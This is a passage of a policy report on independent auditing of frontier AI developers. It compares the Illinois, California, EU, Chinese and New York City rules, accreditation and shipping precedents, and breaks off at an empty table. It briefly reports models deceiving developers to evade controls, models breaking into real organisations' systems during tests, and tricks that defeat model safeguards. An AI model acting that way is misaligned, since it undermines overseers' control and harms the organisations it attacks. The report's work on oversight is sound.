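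AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. A possible solution comes from two American heart associations, which let experts with ties to a competing company discuss medical guidelines but not vote on the affected recommendations.

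Stricter independence rules would shrink an already small pool of auditors, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. A permanent ban on former employees would probably exclude too much expertise to be worthwhile. It would be more practical to keep them off audits of their old employer for a few years, and to remove anyone from an audit as soon as they start talking to the company about a job.

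### Researchers without a contract

Researchers who test a product without the company's permission have no repeat business to protect, but they may still keep quiet because they could be sued or lose their account with the developer if they report honestly. The penalty in the condition above then falls on honest reporting.

In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, on a 2025 paper of the same name, AI researcher Shayne Longpre describes problems with how people report flaws in AI models. Those who find a flaw often email a single company, or post it on social media before anyone else can claim the discovery. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on other developers' models, and those developers might not hear of it. Longpre wants a standard form that makes a flaw easy to reproduce and rank by urgency, and a way to pass each report to every developer it affects.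 He also finds that researchers have too little legal protection and financial incentive to report flaws.

Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", which are promises in law or company policy not to punish good-faith research. They would protect only researchers who follow established good practice, such as giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. A developer could adopt such a policy within weeks and at little cost, but it could also withdraw the policy or decide that an embarrassing critic did not act in good faith. A law would take longer but protect researchers more reliably, although it would have to avoid shielding people who cause real damage and call it research.

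Safe harbours don't give researchers access to a company's records or unreleased models, so they can't replace an audit. They do let outside researchers repeat an auditor's checks without being chosen or paid by the developer. If an auditor reports that a safeguard works and an outside researcher breaks it the next week, the auditor will have to explain why it missed the problem.

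## What audits do laws and pledges require, and have audit laws worked?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, but the requirement does not take effect until 2028. Most other rules either give developers more choice about using outsiders or regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Evidence on whether audit requirements change what companies do therefore comes mainly from a New York City law on hiring software.

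The table compares the main laws with September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Rule | Who is examined, and by whom | How often | Access | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, by an auditor they hire | Yearly from 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
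| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to be examined; the state vets and registers auditors | No set interval | No new right of access | Details of registered auditors | Auditor loses its designation or registration |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable models, by their own staff and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Before release, with later updates | Enough for thorough tests of the model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
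| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion, by the provider or a firm it hires, then by the state | Before launch | Regulators can demand details of data and algorithms | A list of registered services | Suspension of the service |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools, by an independent auditor | Yearly | Not specified | A summary of results | $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |
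| White House accord | Six companies, by internal teams and an outside auditor or evaluator | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | Reports go to a board committee | None |

### Illinois: compulsory audits

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It goes further than the laws of California and New York, which require large developers to disclose safety information but not to hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

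The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both tests are numerical, so a developer has little room to argue that the Act does not apply to it.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and follows it. This resembles the compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed and has the same weakness, which is that the developer writes the framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, protects model weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally, but the Act sets no thresholds of its own. The Act also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion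 of property. It doesn't cover emotional dependence on a chatbot, which Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier safety, but doesn't need approval from a public body. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier safety. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that people still disagree even about the key risks, which will make these standards hard to write.

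Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may require them to read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models, so an auditor who wants to do either may have to argue that it counts as necessary material. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Even state officials are entitled only to a redacted copy, which could make it harder for them to notice a breach.

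The attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit costs. A developer that cared only about money might therefore save little by complying in the first year, although it would probably lose customers if it openly refused. The Act doesn't let the state block a model because of a bad audit.

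Its incident rules are also narrow. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified.

Large developers must pay a fee to share the state's costs of running the Act. The fee does not pay for auditors, whom developers pay directly. Ending these direct payments could make auditors more independent, and if the Illinois General Assembly decided to do so, the state would already have a way to collect the money.

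### California and Virginia: approving the auditors

California's SB 813 sets rules for AI auditors but expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and write procedures for suspending an IVO, for instance over a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity.

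Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which argues for IVOs, describes a fuller version of the idea, in which the government sets the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and licensed private verifiers compete to check them. Competition might produce better methods, but it might also reward the most lenient verifier, since SB 813 lets the company being examined pay for the examination. An earlier draft would have created a state AI standards and safety commission, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law leaves the work to an existing agency.

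A developer may still have a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The rules, as listed in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), address several of the conflicts of interest that today's evaluators have. Auditors cannot examine systems they helped to design. People who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it, and nobody may discuss a job with a company while auditing it. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic could not have worked on a registered audit of the company. An earlier draft also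 made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but legislators removed that rule.

To register, auditors must list the standards they use and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but they don't have to pass a test of competence. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the new independence rules. The audited company receives the report, but AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

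The two states' laws would work better together. A developer that must commission an audit under Illinois law could choose an IVO that California has vetted, but neither state requires it to.

Virginia has only studied the idea. HB 797 would originally have let a state agency license IVOs, according to VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks the state's politics. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it as a mandatory scheme that would add complexity without clear evidence that it would make the public safer. The version in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) instead ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. Cliff Hayes, the delegate behind the bill, said in October that the state would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*). The Transparency Coalition,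 a campaign group that advised legislators on several of these bills, expects a licensing bill early that year if the study goes as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

### The European Union: outside evaluators, with exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risks, but it does not require them to hire outside testers. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The expectation of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't sign must show it another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside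 evaluators.

Under that chapter, qualified independent evaluators should test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

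Both exceptions are reasonable in principle, because repeating every test for a minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a rule that nobody can obey is of little use. But the developer decides first whether an exception applies, and the EU's AI Office can question that decision only after it receives the developer's report. The shortage of auditors could also make the second exception common.

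These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million, which is 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

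In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, from August 2026 to December 2027 for fields such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most providers of hiring and education tools will be able to do their own assessments. An outside body will have to check AI in products that already need such a check, including many medical devices and some safety parts of lifts.

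Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, sets a stricter audit duty. It makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, or audited it for more than ten years in a row. After a critical audit, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. The Illinois Act requires no such reply. Audits under the Digital Services Act cover how platforms recommend and moderate content, and do not generally examine how a developer trains a frontier model.

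### China and other countries

China relies more on the state. Under interim measures from 2023, public generative AI services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with regulators before launch. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a firm.

China's 2024 technical standard is unusually concrete. Providers must test their model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones. These thresholds are easy to check, but answers must also be politically acceptable, and a chatbot that passes could still be dangerous if a skilled hacker used it. China also requires organisations that hold personal data on more than ten million people to audit their handling of it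 at least every two years, though they can usually do the audit themselves.

Few other countries require outside checks of AI. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires an outside body to certify high-risk systems on a government list. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, only requires providers of high-impact AI to try to get certified in advance.

### The White House accord

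Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Its single page of text sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
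2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company could ignore it without paying a fine. In principle, American regulators can act against companies that mislead consumers with false promises, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a loosely worded promise. A separate federal framework for testing models before release is also voluntary, and the government has kept the framework's rules private (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

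Supporters see a pledge as a quick way to get companies to take responsibility. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). With a pledge, companies can invite auditors in now instead of waiting for 2028. The accord also covers unintended hacking even if no one is hurt, and it sends bad findings to directors who can act on them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which legislators could later make compulsory.

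Critics object that the companies can decide for themselves what they have promised. Desai warns that because the accord doesn't define "independent", two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give METR months of access, while the other hires a consultant for a week to read its policies. Amodei, who signed the accord, told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord is probably most useful for companies that already want outside scrutiny, because a company with something to hide can choose a lenient auditor or stop taking part.

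### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

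The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

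*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested how many employers were following the law. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and the required notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for example by counting for more than any other factor in the decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results were more likely to conclude that the law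 did not apply to them.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing system. Auditors struggled to get data, and they disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Industry lobbying had also helped narrow the definition of a covered tool.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

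None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. Some employers may have dropped or quietly fixed biased tools because they expected an audit. But job applicants could rarely have found out, and the city made little effort to check.

### Face analysis: an audit without a law

An older case had a better outcome. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify people's gender from photographs. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. The researchers told the companies the results before publishing them with the companies' names.

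*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test about a year later and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
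| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their improvement, and the worse results of the two companies it hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, suggest that publicity helped. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment like the one in Gujarat, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved too. The named companies could also have tuned their products to pictures like those in the test. Lower error rates also did not settle whether anyone should use the products for purposes such as policing.

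### Why the results differ

Wright and colleagues counted published documents, while Raji and Buolamwini measured errors in a product, so their figures can't show that publicity works better than law. But the circumstances of the two cases differed in ways that probably matter.

In the face-analysis study, the researchers chose the companies and gave them all the same test, so customers could see that Microsoft's product made fewer mistakes than IBM's. In New York, employers decided whether the law covered them, and those that published audits reported on different tools and applicants. A job applicant who found a poor ratio could do little except apply elsewhere. The face-analysis companies could also fix their products with better training data, whereas employers often buy their hiring tools from suppliers and can't change them.

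Publicity has limits as a remedy for frontier AI. It worked on products that anyone could buy and test, but outsiders cannot do the same with a model that its developer uses only internally. The pollution audits in Gujarat also suggest that finding a fault may not be enough without the threat of a penalty.

The Illinois Act avoids New York's worst mistake, because its thresholds leave developers little say over whether the law covers them. But it makes developers hard to compare, because each writes its own framework. A company with a vague framework could look better than a rival that promised more and missed a target. The EU has much stronger penalties, but its exceptions could lead to another kind of null compliance if developers often decide that their new models are similar enough to old ones to qualify. The AI Office could limit this by publishing how many developers use each exception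 and why.

Illinois officials must report on the Act every year from January 2029 and can recommend changes. By then they should have some published audits to compare. If the auditors examined different questions, the state could require common tests and a public reply to each finding. Both would cost less than hiring its own inspectors.

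## How could an audit made in one country be accepted in another?

A developer that sells the same model in Illinois, the European Union and Britain could face three audits that check many of the same things. Exporters of ordinary goods have long had this problem, and they reduce it with a chain of checks that lets a buyer rely on a foreign certificate without knowing anything about the firm that issued it. Parts of this chain already cover AI, but not yet the kind of audit that a frontier developer needs.

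### The chain of trust

Suppose a bank in Nairobi wants software from an Indian company that holds a certificate for managing AI well. The bank has never heard of the certifier, a firm in Mumbai. It can still trust the certificate if every part of the chain works:

1. A published standard sets out what the company must do.
2. The certifier audits the company against that standard.
3. India's national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent and impartial.
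4. Accreditation bodies from other countries examine the Indian one.
5. Accreditors that have signed a recognition agreement, including Kenya's, treat the certificate as equal to one from a certifier they accredited themselves.

The main agreement is now the Multilateral Recognition Arrangement of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a nonprofit registered in New Zealand. On 1 January 2026, Global ACI replaced the International Accreditation Forum, whose arrangement covered certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), whose arrangement covered laboratories and inspection bodies (Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). ILAC's arrangement began in 2000 with 36 accreditors from 28 economies (OECD's *ILAC Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)*). Global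 ACI has members from 142 countries (UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*). Six regional groups support the peer reviews, and each group must pass an evaluation every four years, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the group for the Americas.

The arrangement binds accreditors but not governments, so a ministry that wants to use it must write it into its own rules. NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, offers a model clause under which a country would accept certificates from any body whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". That last condition matters because an accreditor that supervises food laboratories well may know nothing about AI.

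European Accreditation, the regional group for Europe, says the arrangement covers testing laboratories, certifiers of management systems and bodies that verify claims, among others. An audit of a frontier developer would combine elements of all three kinds of work, but none of these categories was designed for it.

Recognition also works less smoothly in practice than in theory. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it had American accreditation for the main AI management standard, in addition to its British and Dutch accreditations. One accreditation should in principle have been enough, but BSI presumably expected some customers to prefer a familiar accreditor.

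### What an AI management certificate shows

That standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. India has adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). It requires a company to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and choose controls to reduce them. The company must also audit itself regularly and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and a certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks (*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026)).

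A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that accredits certifiers, reproduces its main clauses. Auditors need 24 hours of training in this kind of audit and at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. The certifier may not sell its clients advice on AI management, data protection or risk management, and may not outsource the audit. If a client withholds confidential material, the certifier must decide whether a proper audit is still possible, and refuse to start if it is not.

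These rules are sensible for checking how a company manages AI, but a year of AI-related work would hardly prepare someone to find a hidden ability in a frontier model. The audit doesn't require auditors to look for one. Its first stage covers the design of the management system, and its second checks that the company applies the system and follows its own policies.

The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. One developer could allow its chatbot to answer up to 5% of dangerous requests, while a rival sets its limit at 0.1%. Both could earn the same certificate if they document the decision, get the right manager to accept the remaining risk and monitor the results. A company may also leave out controls listed in the annex if it gives reasons, and it proposes which activities the certificate covers. The certifier must check that this scope includes all significant risks relevant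 to the AI system, but a certificate for a customer service might not cover a research laboratory.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a certificate does not confirm that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise product labelling. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes leaving the certifier's verdict unchanged and adding a separate diagnosis of the AI system itself. The paper tries this on a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi.

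Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year. The certificate was still within the usual three-year term in July 2026, when the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. A company can have a good process for finding risks and still miss one, so the disclosure does not show that the certifier made a mistake. But a ministry in another country would have been wrong to treat the certificate as proof that the models were safe.

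The certificate still has some value. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM also hold one, and that nervous corporate customers like to know that an outsider has examined how a company manages AI. A buyer could use it to screen out suppliers with no process for managing AI, then ask the rest for evidence about the model.

### How ships get inspected for many countries at once

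Shipping has the closest precedent for private inspectors whose findings many countries accept. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, check whether ships meet technical rules for hulls and machinery. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it, much as a developer would choose an AI auditor.

International treaties make the country where a ship is registered, known as the flag state, responsible for its safety. Many flag states have few inspectors of their own, so they authorise classification societies to examine ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf. The largest societies act for more than 100 flag states. Other countries normally accept the certificates, but their port inspectors can examine a ship more closely if they have clear grounds to think its condition doesn't match its papers.

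This system let owners avoid expensive repairs. If a surveyor demanded them, the owner could move the ship to a more lenient society or register it in a country with looser checks. A small flag state that earned fees from registration had little reason to object. The leading societies responded in the 1990s by agreeing to pass on a ship's records when it moved to another society, and to insist on overdue repairs. But owners could still go to a society outside the agreement.

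Port inspections reduced the reward for doing so. In 1982, four years after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its cargo off Brittany, 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to coordinate inspections of foreign ships. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and every day in port costs the owner money. The group publishes detentions and ranks flag states and classification societies by their records. Ships whose flag state or classification society has a poor record get more inspections, and ports can ban ships after repeated detentions.

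The group's long-standing formula for ranking flag states takes account of chance. It assumes that inspectors would normally detain 7% of ships. After n inspections over three years, a flag state goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

0.07n + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × n)

With 100 inspections, the black-list limit is about 11.7, so a flag state with 12 detentions would be on the black list. Changing both plus signs to minus signs gives the white-list limit, about 2.3, so a flag state with two detentions would qualify for the white list.

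Detentions fell from about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 to under 5% in 2005, and have mostly been between 3% and 4% since 2010. Publication probably helped, since owners now lose time and flag states lose business over a bad record. But safety rules also became stricter in these years, owners scrapped many old tankers, and the group changed how it chose ships to inspect. It is therefore impossible to tell from the figures how much of the fall was due to the lists.

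AI auditing could copy the published records more easily than the statistics. By the formula above, a flag state needs about 50 inspections without a detention to reach the white list. An AI auditor that examined five frontier developers a year would need ten years to complete that many. A network would therefore have to publish the details of each failure, such as what the auditor missed and why, instead of waiting for a meaningful failure rate.

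Port inspectors can also go aboard the ship, whereas most importing countries only buy access to a model over the internet. These countries can test what the model does, but they can't inspect the developer's computers or interview its staff. Spot checks could still reveal that the version on sale differs from the one in the audit report.

### One audit report in three jurisdictions

In an invented example, a Californian developer hires an auditor in 2028 to meet the Illinois requirement. The developer also wants to use the report in the EU, where the Code of Practice expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models, and to sell the model to a hospital in Leeds. Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The hospital therefore has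 to set its own conditions.

| Finding in the report | Illinois | European Union | Hospital in Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested version blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in English | Counts as evidence if the developer's framework promises such a safeguard | Carries over for the same version; other languages and risks need new tests | Carries over if the hospital gets the same version and settings |
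| Two people must approve any copying of the model's weights | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| The developer follows its own safety framework | Carries over; this is the audit's main question | Must be redone against the Code | Useful background |
| The developer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Does not replace the audit | Does not prove compliance with the AI Act | Can be a condition of purchase |
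| The remaining risk is acceptable | Judged by the developer's framework | Must be redone by EU criteria | Must be redone for patients |

Another country can accept an audit's factual findings more readily than its judgements. Nobody needs to count the 990 blocked requests again if the auditor recorded the method and the model version. But a risk that seems acceptable in an office assistant may be unacceptable on a hospital ward. The factual findings can also go out of date, because the developer could change the approval rule the following week.

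European regulators might also want a certificate under a different standard. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not automatically mean compliance with the AI Act. CEPA reports that in July 2026 European standards bodies published a separate standard on quality controls for providers of high-risk AI. It overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001 but is not interchangeable with it. Once the European Commission recognises the new standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant law.

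The European regulator and the hospital also have to see the report. Under the rules that NABCB reproduces, a certifier may not normally show a client's information to anyone else without the client's written consent. If AI auditors worked under the same rule, a developer could share a good report and withhold a bad one. The audit contract, signed before anyone knows the result, should therefore name the foreign bodies that will receive the report.

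Suppose the auditor tested the wrong version by mistake, and the version on sale blocks only 900 of the 1,000 requests. Any legal action would usually be against the developer first. Illinois could sue if the developer had broken its framework, the EU could fine it if it had broken the AI Act, and the hospital could claim under its purchase contract. If the developer had to pay, it might try to recover the money from the auditor, subject to any limit in their contract.

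It is much less certain that the hospital could sue the auditor directly, and courts have disagreed in similar cases about ships. In 1995 Britain's House of Lords ruled that a classification society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost on the *Nicholas H*, which sank after the society's surveyor let it sail with temporary repairs. But French courts held the Italian society RINA partly responsible for the oil spill from the tanker *Erika*, which sank in 1999, and France's highest court upheld this in 2012.

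Accreditation does not settle who pays when an audit is wrong. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an alternative, but only for damage caused by failures in the certification work, and it expressly excludes product liability. A government that accepted a foreign audit would not be agreeing to pay for its errors. A recognition agreement for AI should therefore specify who may rely on a report, which country's courts would hear a claim and how much the auditor could owe. Unlimited liability would deter auditors, who are already few, but they would have less reason to be careful if they had no liability at all.

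### Who would accredit the auditors?

Anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. A BSI notice on ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), mentions fears of a "wild west" of unchecked firms, though BSI benefits from those fears. Training bodies now offer their own credentials. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warns that these bodies could compete by making their credentials cheaper and quicker to earn. It calls for policymakers to set a minimum for training, as Canada did for privacy auditors.

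Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An auditor might, for example, qualify for AAL-1 work before AAL-2, and need a separate endorsement to test cyberattack skills. Tiers and endorsements suit the field better than a single pass or fail, because few organisations can do every part of a frontier audit. Brundage and colleagues expect evaluators to set up the programme, but would leave it to policymakers to create the "auditor of auditors".

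They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. These would be the nearest equivalent to shipping's detention records. But neither body would automatically be trusted abroad. Foreign accreditors would need to examine an American overseer, as accreditors already examine one another, before other governments had good reason to trust its decisions.

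Britain has started with the auditors. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, the quality of what assurance firms sold was unclear when the government published its roadmap in September 2025. The government promised to bring together a consortium to build an AI assurance profession, write a skills framework and set out what information auditors need from developers. It also promised an innovation fund, worth £11 million according to *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026).

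The roadmap still seems to be policy, although the government's website now labels it as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. Work has continued. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, launched the consortium in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. Narayan was still the minister in October, when he gave the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), although he now belongs to a new department.

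Progress has been modest. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported in September that the consortium was still working on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills framework and the guide to information access. Professional certification was due to start with AI auditing, but Britain still had no professional body to uphold standards. The most concrete result is a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which the government is funding with £10.5 million (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). Better measurement could make audit results easier to compare across borders.

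A professional qualification would help foreign buyers judge an auditor's skill, but they would learn little from it about the auditor's firm. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, employed many licensed accountants. Britain would still need a way to check the firms, and none of the roadmap's commitments obliges a developer to hire a qualified auditor.

### One standard or several?

A single international standard would give developers one set of questions and let buyers compare the answers. It would also save money. Suppose a full audit costs $1 million, of which $750,000 is for gathering facts and $250,000 is for judging them. Three separate audits would cost $3 million, while three judgements based on one set of facts would cost $1.5 million. Smaller companies would benefit most, since CEPA expects them to struggle with the cost of meeting both the ISO and the European standard.

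The main drawbacks are slowness and disagreement. The standard for certifiers came out 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, while a frontier model can change in days. Governments also disagree about what a model should refuse to say, so a common pass mark might cover only the few risks they all agree on. If a common standard left out a danger, auditors everywhere might miss it too.

If countries accept audits done to each other's standards, they don't have to agree on everything, and each can add tests for its own languages and laws. But a developer could then seek its audit in the most lenient country, as shipowners have done by registering ships in countries with lax rules. Separate deals between countries would also take a lot of work. The ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, whereas each would only have to join a shared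 arrangement once.

*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), co-written by Costa Rica's technology minister, suggests that the United Nations develop a common safety baseline from existing principles and standards. It also suggests that a few countries run joint trials to find out whether their different regulatory systems can work together. Such trials are a good idea because nobody yet knows how often two regulators would reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

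Governments could accept foreign AI audits in stages, as Asia-Pacific economies can with tests of telecommunications equipment. Those economies have an intergovernmental agreement that takes effect between the ones that choose to take part, according to OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations*. In its first phase, they accept each other's laboratory reports but still approve the equipment themselves. In its second, they can accept the approvals too. For AI, governments could first accept well-documented test results from accredited auditors while keeping their own pass marks. They could accept full audit conclusions once the auditors had a public track record. Each government should keep the right to repeat a test and to stop accepting an auditor whose findings prove unreliable.

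## Which international organisations could coordinate the work?

A government that relies on a foreign audit wants to know whether the auditor looked for the right dangers, used sound tests and answered to a competent regulator. International bodies already do some work on which dangers to look for and how to test for them. None yet checks how well governments oversee AI developers, and none has the right to inspect a frontier developer.

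| Body | Job it could do | Members | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
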